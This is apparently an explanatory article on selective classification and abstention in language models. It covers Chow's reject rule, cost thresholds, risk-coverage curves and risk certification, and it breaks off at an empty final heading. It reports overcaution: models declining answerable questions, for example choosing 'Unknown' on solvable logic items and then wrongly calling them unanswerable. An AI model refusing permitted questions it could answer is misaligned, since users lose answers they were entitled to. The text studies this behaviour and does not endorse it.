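# Selective classification, the reject option and training language models to say "I don't know"

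## What it means for a model to decline to answer

Selective classification is the part of machine learning concerned with systems that may decline to make a prediction. Such a system answers the cases where it is likely to be right and passes the others to a person or a slower method, or leaves them unanswered. Declining is called abstention. Older papers call it rejection, and they call the permission to do it the reject option. The idea began with machines that read printed characters. It now also applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations, and one remedy is to get the model to reply "I don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong. A system that declines more often usually makes fewer mistakes, but it also withholds some answers that would have been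 right, and the two kinds of failure are seldom equally serious.

### A predictor and a gate

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, it might take a scanned character and return a letter of the alphabet. An ordinary classifier returns a label for every input, even when the scan is smudged. Most classifiers also return a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the label is more likely to be right.

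El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the version that may decline a formal shape, and later work has kept it. A selective classifier is a pair (f, g). The first part, f, is the ordinary classifier. The second, g, is a selection function that maps each input to 1 (accept) or 0 (decline):

(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and "don't know" if g(x) = 0.

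The 2010 definition is slightly more general than this. It lets g take any value between 0 and 1 and treats that value as the probability of accepting. Most practical systems instead compute a confidence score and accept when it reaches an abstention threshold t. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, describe g as a gatekeeper for f. The description fits because f often stays unchanged. It may be too expensive to retrain, or its owner may not allow access to its internals, and g can still be added in either case.

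Two numbers describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of the answered inputs that it answers wrongly. Write e(x) = 1 when f(x) is wrong and e(x) = 0 when it is right, and let E stand for the average over the inputs the system will meet. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]  and  selective risk = E[e(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)].

The denominator in the second formula counts only the answered cases. If g accepts everything, coverage is 1 and selective risk is the ordinary error rate. If g accepts nothing, the system makes no errors but is useless. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with about 93.5% accuracy when it labelled everything. They set a threshold aimed at an error rate of 1%. With this threshold, the network labelled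 about 79% of the test photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong.

Neither number shows which cases the model declined to answer. Fisch and colleagues raise this problem for lung-cancer scans, where a selective classifier may make predictions only for patients whose outcome is clear, which are the predictions a radiologist needs least.

### Four outcomes

Suppose we could see, for every question, whether the system answered or declined, and whether the answer it gave or would have given was correct. Each question would then fall into one of four cells.

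| | The system answers | The system declines |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer is, or would have been, right | Right answer | Needless refusal |
| Its answer is, or would have been, wrong | Wrong answer | Warranted refusal |

An invented example shows how the cells relate to coverage and selective risk. A system that must answer 100 questions gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Its owner adds a gate that holds back 30 answers, 22 of them wrong and 8 right. The system now gives 62 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Coverage is 70%, and selective risk has fallen from 30% to 8 in 70, or about 11%. Whether avoiding 22 errors is worth losing 8 right answers depends on how harmful an error is compared with a refusal, which the table does not show.

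Needless and warranted refusals look the same from outside. A user can check a wrong answer against an encyclopaedia, but "I don't know" contains nothing to check. Telling the two kinds of refusal apart requires the answer the model would have given. If a separate gate decides whether to decline, the predictor f has already produced that answer and the system can log it. If the refusal is the model's only output, researchers have to get an answer some other way, usually by asking again.

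Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested three language models on logic questions that each had a correct answer of True or False. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When the models had to answer those same questions without the third option, they got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when asked to explain their abstentions, they said the question was objectively unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. A model's own explanation therefore did not show which cell the refusal belonged in. The word "Unknown" mattered little, since the models chose an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" almost as often.

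By the table's definition, 66% of those refusals were needless. But some of the would-be right answers may have been lucky guesses, which the table does not separate from knowledge. With only two options, a random guess is right half the time, so if the models guessed at random whenever they could not work out the answer, they could solve only about a third of the questions.

Researchers therefore need a convention for what a model "would have answered", and their choice affects how many refusals count as warranted. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten responses to each trivia question. In their main setting, they counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. Under that rule, a refusal is warranted even if the model is right nine times in ten, though a laxer rule would class it as needless. Their four categories closely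 match those in the table: right answers are "known knowns", warranted refusals "known unknowns", wrong answers "unknown unknowns", and needless refusals "unknown knowns".

Another convention labels questions without regard to the model. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, presents a scoring table with a label marking each question as one to answer or decline. If the labels depend only on the question, a model that declines an answerable question counts as over-cautious even when its answer would have been wrong. This is too harsh for a study of knowledge limits because it penalises the behaviour the researchers want.

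### Three reasons for declining

Wen and colleagues sort the reasons for abstaining into three categories: the model's knowledge (it may be insufficient), the query (it may have no answer), and human values (the request may be harmful).

Whether a question is beyond a model's knowledge depends on the model. A small model may be unable to name the architect of a provincial town hall when a larger model or a local resident could. Other questions have no answer, which may be because they rest on a false premise, leave out something essential, or ask for what nobody could know. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes unanswerable questions, which no system or person could answer from the given passage, from selective prediction, in which a model should abstain when its own answer would be wrong. Unanswerable questions occupy only the bottom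 row of the four-outcome table, because every direct answer to them is wrong and every refusal is warranted.

A model refuses a harmful request because answering could cause harm, even if the answer would be correct. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may be nearly certain of the answer, and more confidence would only make the answer more dangerous. The trade-off between coverage and errors applies to the first two grounds for declining but not to this one, and research on refusing harmful requests has mostly developed separately.

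Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety are less distinct inside the models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 sets of matched prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find somebody's phone number. The model should decline for lack of knowledge if the person is fictional, and for safety if the person is real and private. For each kind of refusal, the researchers measured how the network's internal activity shifted between a prompt the model should refuse and its harmless counterpart. The two shifts pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement, where 1 would mean identical directions. Features specific to each kind appeared mainly in the later layers. Training a model to refuse on one ground may therefore also increase its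 refusals on the other, and a model that says "I can't help with that" too often may have learned to do so from either kind of training.

### Declining in words

A classifier chooses from a list of labels, while a language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It can give the same correct answer as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a whole paragraph, so evaluators need a rule for what counts as correct. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the reference answer appeared anywhere in the response, a method that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on the trivia set they used. Confidence is also harder to measure. A classifier's highest label probability can serve as its confidence score, but a language model's token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, not how likely the answer is to be true.

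In a classical selective classifier, "don't know" is not one of the labels, and only the gate g can produce it. A language model can write "I don't know" as it writes any other text, so the same network can be both predictor and gate. This allows two approaches, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call selective answering and abstention training in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. In selective answering, the model always writes an answer, and a separate step withholds it if its confidence score is below a threshold. In abstention training, developers change the model's weights so that the model itself decides when to decline. Developers can change a threshold at any time, but the coverage of a model trained to abstain is largely fixed when training ends.

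Refusals in words also come in degrees. Wen and colleagues give an example of partial abstention, in which a response says it can't answer and then guesses what the answer might be. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test set for abstention, "I am not sure" counts as abstaining, and so does a reply that points out what is wrong with the question. A direct answer without enough caveats does not count. Measured coverage therefore depends on which replies the grader treats as abstentions, a problem that did not arise with the character readers.

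How readily a model declines depends largely on its training, which usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Nearly all of its factual knowledge comes from this stage, as do the gaps in that knowledge. A 2024 survey by Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention in pretraining.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example prompts with the responses they want and adjust the weights to make those responses more likely. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) attributes much hallucination to this stage. The examples pair every question with an answer, including answers the model didn't learn in pretraining, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows. The original chat model that Cheng and colleagues started from fits this account, since very few of its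 responses contained phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure".

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from an automatic check against a known answer. Unlike fine-tuning on examples, this method lets developers assign separate scores to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and so set how heavily training penalizes errors relative to abstentions.

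### From character readers to abstention rewards

C. K. Chow published on character recognition with a reject option in 1957 and gave the general rule for when to reject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). El-Yaniv and Wiener developed the theory of selective classification in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in 2017, and Kamath, Jia and Liang applied it to question answering in 2020. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" followed, with R-Tuning in November 2023 and work by Cheng and colleagues two months later. Reward functions that rank abstaining above a wrong answer were in use by 2024, when Wen and colleagues described one in their survey. TruthRL (2025) used fixed scores for right answers, abstentions and errors, and the variants UCPO and TIAR appeared in 2026. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gave a theoretical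 critique, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared trained abstention with thresholds the same year.

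## When declining costs less than answering

Once someone assigns a numerical penalty to an error and another to a refusal, the best policy is to answer only when the probability of being right is above a single threshold.

### Chow's rule

Chow worked out the rule at the Burroughs Corporation, for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and the machine compared samples of that signal with the signal expected from each possible character. Worn print and electrical noise made some signals ambiguous. One safeguard was to reject a character when the second-best match was too close to the best. Chow's 1957 paper treated this as one of many possible schemes and used statistical decision theory to find the best one. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both of Chow's papers on the subject in *Machine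 Recognition of Patterns*.

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs c and a rejection costs d. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right, given everything the system has observed. If it answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs (1 − p)·c on average. Declining costs d whatever the truth is. Declining is therefore cheaper when

d < (1 − p)·c,  that is, when  p < 1 − d/c.

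The right-hand side is the abstention threshold t. If an error costs 10 and a rejection costs 2, then t = 0.8. At p = 0.7, answering costs 3 on average, so the system should decline. At p = 0.9, answering costs 1 on average, so the system should answer.

Chow's more general version allows a loss for correct answers and a different loss for each kind of confusion, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The machine calculates the expected loss of each possible output, including rejection, and picks the output with the lowest. This rule reduces to the simple threshold when all errors carry the same loss and all rejections carry the same loss.

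A low threshold t may have no effect. A classifier with k labels always gives at least one label a probability of 1/k or more, so it never declines if t is below 1/k. With two labels, the option to decline is useful only if the penalty for declining is less than half the penalty for an error. A language model answering an open question has no such minimum. Its best guess at an obscure date may have a 5% chance of being right, so even a threshold of 0.1 would make it decline.

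### The same rule as a penalty or a credit

Work on language models usually uses points instead of costs. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, the error penalty. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)·λ on average, which is more than abstaining earns when p > λ/(1 + λ).

This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ. Substituting d = 1 and c = 1 + λ into Chow's threshold gives 1 − 1/(1 + λ) = λ/(1 + λ).

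Another version pays for abstaining. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. Since answering earns p on average, it pays exactly when p is above t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives the conversion between the two scales. If U is a score under the penalty λ = t/(1 − t), the matching score under the credit is

R = t + (1 − t)·U.

Substituting 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) for U gives 1, t and 0, the values in the credit version. The conversion only rescales and shifts the scores, so for a given t it cannot change which of two systems scores higher.

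| Error penalty λ | Cost of a refusal as a share of the cost of an error (d/c) | Threshold t, and the equivalent credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 0.9 |

The top row describes an ordinary test that counts only right answers. A refusal scores the same as an error, so a guess can never do worse than "I don't know". In the bottom row, one error cancels nine right answers. The penalty λ rises steeply as the threshold t approaches 1, from 9 at t = 0.9 to 99 at t = 0.99.

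The two scales rank systems identically, but at t = 0.9 the gaps between scores are ten times larger on the penalty scale. A wrong answer scores 9 points below an abstention on that scale, compared with 0.9 on the credit scale, and a right answer scores 1 point above an abstention, compared with 0.1. On the penalty scale, a model that answers too freely can therefore look far worse than one that always abstains, while on the credit scale it looks only slightly worse. Developers can use either scale in a training reward, and examiners can print it in the question as an open rubric.

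### When needless and warranted refusals cost different amounts

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty d to every refusal. But a warranted refusal may only make the user spend time looking elsewhere, while a needless one also withholds a right answer. Let w be the penalty for a wrong answer, n for a needless refusal and a for a warranted one. A right answer still has no penalty.

Answering costs (1 − p)·w on average, as before. If the system declines, the refusal is needless with probability p and warranted with probability 1 − p, so declining costs p·n + (1 − p)·a. Declining is cheaper when

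p·n + (1 − p)·a < (1 − p)·w.

Moving the a term to the right gives p·n < (1 − p)·(w − a), and solving for p gives

p < (w − a)/(w − a + n).

If w = 10, n = 2 and a = 1, the threshold is 9/11, or about 0.82. If n, the penalty for a needless refusal, rises to 4, the threshold falls to 0.69, and at n = 9 it is 0.5. If n falls to 1, both kinds of refusal carry the same penalty, so Chow's original formula applies and the threshold is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. At n = 0 a needless refusal carries no penalty, and the system should decline unless it is certain.

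The cost of a warranted refusal affects the threshold less in this example. Lowering a from 1 to 0 raises the threshold only from 0.82 to 0.83. But if a rose to w, declining would be no better than answering even when the answer was wrong, so the system should always answer.

The decision depends on the three costs only through the ratio (w − a)/n, which compares what a refusal saves when the answer would have been wrong with what it loses when the answer would have been right. In the worked case the ratio is 4.5, so the system should answer only when the odds of being right are better than 4.5 to 1. Two organisations with different costs will want the same threshold if their ratios are equal, so nobody can work out the separate costs from the threshold alone.

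With these costs, the gate in the earlier example of 100 questions was worth using. Its 22 warranted refusals saved 9 each, or 198 in all, while its 8 needless refusals cost 16 in all. The gate would have been worth using until a needless refusal cost almost 25, more than twice as much as an error. Even so, it may have been badly set. Only 27% of the withheld answers were right, but some of them may have been nearly certain to be right, and some of the 70 answers it let through may have had less than an 82% chance of being right.

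In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) scored agents that answer questions about intensive-care records by writing database queries. A refusal earns 1 point if the database lacks the information and 0 if it could have supplied the answer. A right answer earns 1, and any other answer loses λ. If ε is the probability that the question is unanswerable, declining earns ε on average instead of 0, so the confidence threshold for answering rises from λ/(1 + λ) to (λ + ε)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, it rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Only about 3% of the test questions were unanswerable, and the researchers found that using the exact threshold changed none of their reported scores by more than 0.01.

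This score gives no points for a refusal that prevents a wrong answer to an answerable question, because it classes refusals by whether the question is answerable, not by whether the agent would have answered it correctly. Giving 1 point for those refusals as well would make the best threshold (1 + λ)/(2 + λ), which is 0.67 at λ = 1. The best threshold can therefore depend considerably on which refusals count as warranted.

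Raising the stakes had a large effect. At λ = 1, a GPT-4o agent answered 84% of the questions and got 54% of those answers right. Song and colleagues added a monitor that screened out unanswerable questions and applied Chow's rule to the finished answers. Coverage fell to 55%, accuracy on the answered questions rose to 69%, and the average score rose from 0.08 to 0.24. At λ = 9, the agent alone scored −3.02. With the monitor, which withheld almost every answer, it scored 0.03, the same as a system that refuses every question. Too few of its answers had a 90% chance of being right for the agent to be worth using at those stakes.

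### How many refusals it takes to remove an error

Chow (1970) studied how errors change as the threshold moves, using t for the highest error probability the system will accept. This section instead follows *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970), which defines t as the lowest acceptable probability of being right. The threshold here is therefore 1 minus Chow's t.

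Let R be the share of cases the system rejects and E the share of all cases that it answers wrongly. E is not selective risk, since its denominator includes the rejected cases. It equals selective risk times coverage. Now raise the threshold very slightly. The newly rejected cases are the ones whose probability of being right was almost exactly t, so each had an error probability of 1 − t. Rejecting a further small share ΔR removes (1 − t)·ΔR of errors and t·ΔR of right answers. The slope of the trade-off curve is therefore

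dE/dR = −(1 − t).

At a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, rejecting two more cases removes one error on average. At t = 0.9, removing one error takes an average of ten more rejections, nine of which would have been correct answers. The best rule rejects the most doubtful cases first, so each further rejection removes fewer errors on average.

Chow's simplest example has two equally common classes and one measurement, v, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the first class and between 0.5 and 2.5 in the second. A value below 0.5 must come from the first class, and a value above 1 must come from the second. The classes overlap between 0.5 and 1. Half of the first class and a quarter of the second fall in this range, which makes 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 of all cases. The best guess there is the first class, which is right two times in three.

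A system that answers everything is wrong in 1/8 of all cases. If it rejects the overlap, it makes no errors, but its coverage drops to 5/8. It rejects three cases for every error it avoids, so rejecting the overlap is better if an error is more than three times as bad as a rejection. With any threshold up to 2/3 the system answers everything, and with any higher threshold it rejects the whole overlap. To get coverage between 5/8 and 1, it has to reject some of the overlap cases at random.

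Most problems allow a more gradual trade between errors and rejections. Chow also considers two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of the same width, where the best rule rejects a band around the midpoint. If the two averages lie two standard deviations apart, his formulas give an error rate of 15.9% with no rejection. A threshold of 0.75 rejects 26.5% of cases and reduces errors to 6.1% of all cases. Raising it to 0.9 rejects 52.1% and reduces errors to 1.8%. The first step adds about 2.7 rejections for each error removed, and the second adds about 6.

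Because the threshold fixes the slope at every point, an engineer who records how many cases the machine rejects at each threshold can calculate the error rate from those counts, without checking any answers. Chow recommended this because people had to inspect the answers to find errors, whereas the machine could count its own rejections. He also suggested comparing the calculated trade-off with a measured one to test the statistical model behind the machine. The calculation fails if the machine's probabilities are wrong, which a gap between the two curves can reveal.

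Hellman and Raviv used the same reasoning to derive a limit on the rejection rate R. Each rejected case has an error probability above 1 − t, where t is the confidence threshold, and the rejected cases can't account for more errors than the system would make if it answered everything. So R can be no larger than the error rate without rejection divided by 1 − t. If a system that would get 5% of all cases wrong rejects more than 20% of them at a threshold of 0.75, its confidence scores are too low.

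### Setting a cost, a risk limit or a coverage target

Many organisations cannot say what a refusal costs. They may find it easier to limit selective risk and maximise coverage within that limit, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did when they aimed for a 1% error rate on photographs. If they have staff for only a fixed number of referrals, they may instead fix the coverage and minimise selective risk.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, call these two problems the bounded-improvement model and the bounded-abstention model. They prove that both have solutions of the same form as the cost problem's. The predictor gives the answer with the lowest expected loss. The gate accepts cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and may accept those exactly at the threshold at random with a fixed probability.

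Chow's overlapping classes show why the random part is needed. Suppose the owner requires 80% coverage. The clear cases provide only 62.5%, so the system must also answer some of the overlap cases, which all have the same probability of being right. Answering a random 47% of them reaches the target with a selective risk of 7.3%. If the owner instead caps selective risk at 5%, the system can answer about 29% of the overlap cases, for 73.5% coverage. Minimising cost never requires a random choice, because answering and declining cost the same at the threshold.

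Because of this shared form, anyone who sets a risk limit or a coverage target also implicitly sets a cost for refusals. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa) gives an explicit relation between the target risk and the cost of rejection. Selective risk is an average over all answered cases, while the threshold applies to the least certain of them, so a 10% cap on selective risk allows a threshold below 0.9. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of about 0.69 is enough to meet the cap, and a threshold of 0.9 brings selective risk down to 3.7%. An owner who chose the 10% cap would be acting as if a refusal cost almost a third as much as an error, and might not agree with that ratio if someone stated it.

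The three policies also behave differently when the questions change. If the questions get harder, a system with a cost-based threshold answers fewer of them, and its selective risk still cannot exceed 1 − t as long as its probabilities are calibrated. A system with a coverage target has to lower its threshold and give answers it would previously have withheld. Fixed coverage suits a team with a limited number of reviewers, but their capacity then determines how many errors reach the user.

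### When the probabilities are wrong

So far p has been the true probability of being right, but a real system has only an estimate of it. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence on a group of questions and gets 70% of them right. With λ = 9 the threshold is 0.9, so the model answers and loses an average of 2 points per question, when it could have scored 0 by declining.

An error in the estimated probability does harm only if it moves a case across the threshold t. If t = 0.8, a model that estimates 0.97 when the true probability is 0.92 still makes the right decision. A wrong decision adds an expected cost of c·|p − t|, where c is the cost of a wrong answer and p is the true probability. If c = 10, answering a question with p = 0.75 costs only 0.5 more than declining it. Losses are large when p is far from the threshold and the model puts the case on the wrong side, as when it is confident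 in answers that are usually false.

If a model exaggerates its confidence but still ranks its answers correctly, the developer can easily recalibrate it by using labelled examples to map each reported confidence to the share of answers that were right. Song and colleagues do this before applying Chow's threshold. To meet a risk limit or a coverage target, the developer needs only the ranking, because the right cut-off can be found by experiment. Franc and colleagues give two ways to learn such a ranking from examples when the classifier is a black box.

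A faulty ranking is harder to correct. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) give an example with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions. Near the overlap, a hypothetical classifier overestimates the probability of the first class and underestimates that of the second. A single threshold then accepts some cases of the first class that it should reject and rejects some of the second that it should accept. Raising the threshold corrects the first mistake but makes the second worse. Using a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second can restore the best decisions exactly.

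They report a general proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This guarantee is weak, because setting all the class thresholds to the same value gives Chow's rule. Whether separate thresholds do better in practice depends on the errors in the probability estimates and on having enough data to find good thresholds.

Fumera and colleagues tested the idea on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England. Two classifiers, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network, sorted the pixels into sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. The search procedure raised the class thresholds in small steps, each time choosing the change that gained the most accuracy per extra rejection. At rejection rates between 0% and 20%, separate thresholds gave both classifiers a better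 trade-off between accuracy and rejection than a single threshold did. But the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels they used to measure accuracy. Five adjustable thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set more closely than one can, so some of the advantage might disappear on new images.

A language model has no fixed list of classes, but its confidence could be uneven across subjects in the same way. If its confidence were too high on minor historical figures and too low on arithmetic, a single threshold would let through too many wrong answers about those figures and withhold too many correct sums. A developer could set a threshold for each subject, but would need questions with known answers for each one.

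## Risk-coverage curves: measuring a system that may decline

Each threshold gives a system one coverage and one selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold, so researchers can compare systems before deciding how to weigh errors against abstentions.

### A curve from ten predictions

Suppose a system makes ten predictions. Sorted from most to least confident, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. As we lower the confidence threshold for answering, the system gives these predictions as answers one at a time, in that order.

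| Answered | Latest prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.7 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 0.2 |
| 8 | right | 0.8 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.2 |
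| 9 | wrong | 0.9 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.4 |

Selective risk is 0 at coverage 0.3, 0.17 at coverage 0.6 and 0.40 at full coverage. The last column is E, which Chow plotted against rejections.

Risk on this curve sometimes falls as coverage grows. It is 0.25 at coverage 0.4 and lower at 0.6, so stopping at 0.4 gives fewer answers and a higher risk. If the scores were the true probabilities of being right, each new case would be at least as doubtful as those already accepted, and the expected risk could never fall as coverage grew. A dip therefore comes from either a faulty ranking or chance.

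The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. For a finite sample, it is the average of the selective risks in the table, here 0.19. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same average for language models. Lower is better, but this system can't reach zero even with a perfect confidence score, because four of its ten predictions are wrong. If the score ranked all six right predictions first, the risk would stay at 0 up to coverage 0.6 and then rise through 1/7, 2/8 and 3/9 to 4/10, for an area of 0.11. A random order would give an expected risk of 0.4 at every coverage, and therefore an expected area of 0.4.

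The predictor's accuracy fixes the right-hand end of the curve, and the way the confidence score ranks its errors determines how far the risk falls as coverage decreases. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores for the same network, which classified ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. One score was the network's highest label probability. The other measured how much the output varied when the network was run repeatedly with random parts switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

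Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between a system's curve and the curve for perfect ordering. In the ten predictions, the gap at coverage 0.6 is 1/6. They trace such gaps to noise in the labels, a predictor too weak for the task, mistakes in ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. The confidence score is responsible for only part of the gap. If an image is so blurred that its label is effectively random, perfect ordering requires knowing whether the prediction happens to match that label, which no real score can determine.

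Recalibration hardly moves the curve, and so does little to close the gap, because it changes the probability attached to each answer but rarely the order of the answers. Rabanser and Papernot found that the ordering improved meaningfully only with methods that also used the network's internal features. Such features don't always help. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) combined two ordinary confidence scores for a photograph classifier, then added the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class. Adding the distance reduced how often the combined score ranked a random right prediction above a random wrong one from 92.4% to 88.1%. The test covered one network on one data set and used a deliberately simple distance measure.

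### When a system can avoid every error

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a learner can answer a guaranteed share of cases without ever being wrong. They studied the noise-free case, in which an unknown rule determines every label and the learner has a class of candidate rules that includes the true one. The learner sees m labelled examples and discards every candidate that mislabels any of them. It then answers a new case only if all the surviving candidates agree on its label. The true rule survives, so every answer matches it and selective risk is zero.

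No other method that guarantees zero error can answer more cases, because it would have to answer a case on which two surviving rules disagree. Either could be the true rule, and the answer would be wrong under at least one of them.

The remaining question is how many cases the survivors agree on. If the class contains a finite number of rules |F|, then with probability at least 1 − δ

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

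With 100 candidate rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner is guaranteed to answer at least 92.8% of cases. With 10,000 examples the figure is 99.3%, but with 70 the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of rules, whereas in ordinary learning without abstention it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, for some classes, no method can improve on the linear requirement by more than a constant factor.

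Infinite classes can be much worse. Suppose the class is all the straight lines that divide a plane in two, and the cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true line passing between them. The surviving lines are only certain to agree inside the two polygons formed by the examples seen on each arc. Any new case lies on an arc, outside these polygons, so some surviving line puts it on the wrong side. The learner therefore has to decline every new case, however many examples it has seen.

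That arrangement is a worst case. If the data come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a coverage guarantee that improves with more examples. The learner gives the new case one label and checks whether a line can still separate the data, then repeats the check with the other label. It declines if both checks succeed, so it doesn't have to list the surviving lines.

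Real labels contain noise, and the true rule may lie outside the learner's class. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, extended the theory to such problems with a weaker guarantee. Under a technical condition on the errors, the learner can match the best rule in its class on the cases it answers, and the share it declines shrinks as examples accumulate. The exact method requires a computationally impractical search, so they used an approximation.

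### Guaranteeing a risk limit for a finished network

The 2017 algorithm of Geifman and El-Yaniv works with any trained network and allows a small error rate. Its inputs are the network, a confidence score, m labelled cases, a target risk r* and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. It searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target:

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and place the threshold at the middle one.
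2. Count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true selective risk.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it. Repeat from step 2, halving the range each time.

The search takes about log₂ m steps. The bound in step 3 is the error rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would be very unlikely. It is the value of b that solves

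Σ C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ′, summing from j = 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The value δ′ is δ divided by the number of steps, because each step is another chance for a lucky sample to make a bad threshold look good.

The bound can be far above the observed risk. The three most confident of the ten predictions were all correct, but a system that is wrong 63% of the time would get three in a row right about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the risk is therefore 63%, before any correction for the search. With 5,000 labelled cases and δ = 0.001, the search takes 13 steps, and certifying a risk of at most 1% requires at least 943 accepted cases, even if none of them is wrong.

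The algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is no higher than b. This assumes that the labelled sample and all future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The guarantee applies to the average over answered cases, not to any single answer, and it doesn't ensure any particular coverage. With a poor confidence score, the algorithm may decline nearly everything or return a bound well above the target.

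Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with δ = 0.001. On photographs in 100 classes, a target of 10% gave 60% coverage and a target of 2% gave 21%. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 network covered 65% of photographs at a 10% target and 26% at 2%. When a prediction counted as correct if any of the network's five best guesses was right, a 2% target gave 59% coverage. These results are from 2017, and a more accurate network would have higher coverage at the same targets.

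In all 38 of their test results, the error rate on fresh photographs stayed below the bound, often only just. For ResNet-50 at the 10% target, it was 9.88% against a bound of 10.00%. An occasional result above the bound would not have contradicted the guarantee, which limits the true error rate, not the rate in any one batch. The gap between the limit and the observed rate was wider in Gogulapati's experiment. With a 5% target and 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, the system using the best single score answered 84.8% of test images and got only 2.05% of them wrong. The procedure was this conservative because its bounds had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once. With 250 labelled images, it could not certify any threshold at 5% for either of the scores that used the distance signal.

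Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how much labelled data an owner needs to certify that a system meets a target for selective risk. Suppose the target is at most 10%, the true risk is 5%, and the guarantee may fail with probability 5%. For an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate, the owner needs 179 labelled cases that the system answers. To certify 50 groups separately, such as 50 kinds of request, the owner needs 450 in each group. If the true risk is 9%, this rises to 13,407 per group. An owner who sets a target close to the system's true risk may therefore never be able to prove that the system meets it.

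### Why one number misleads

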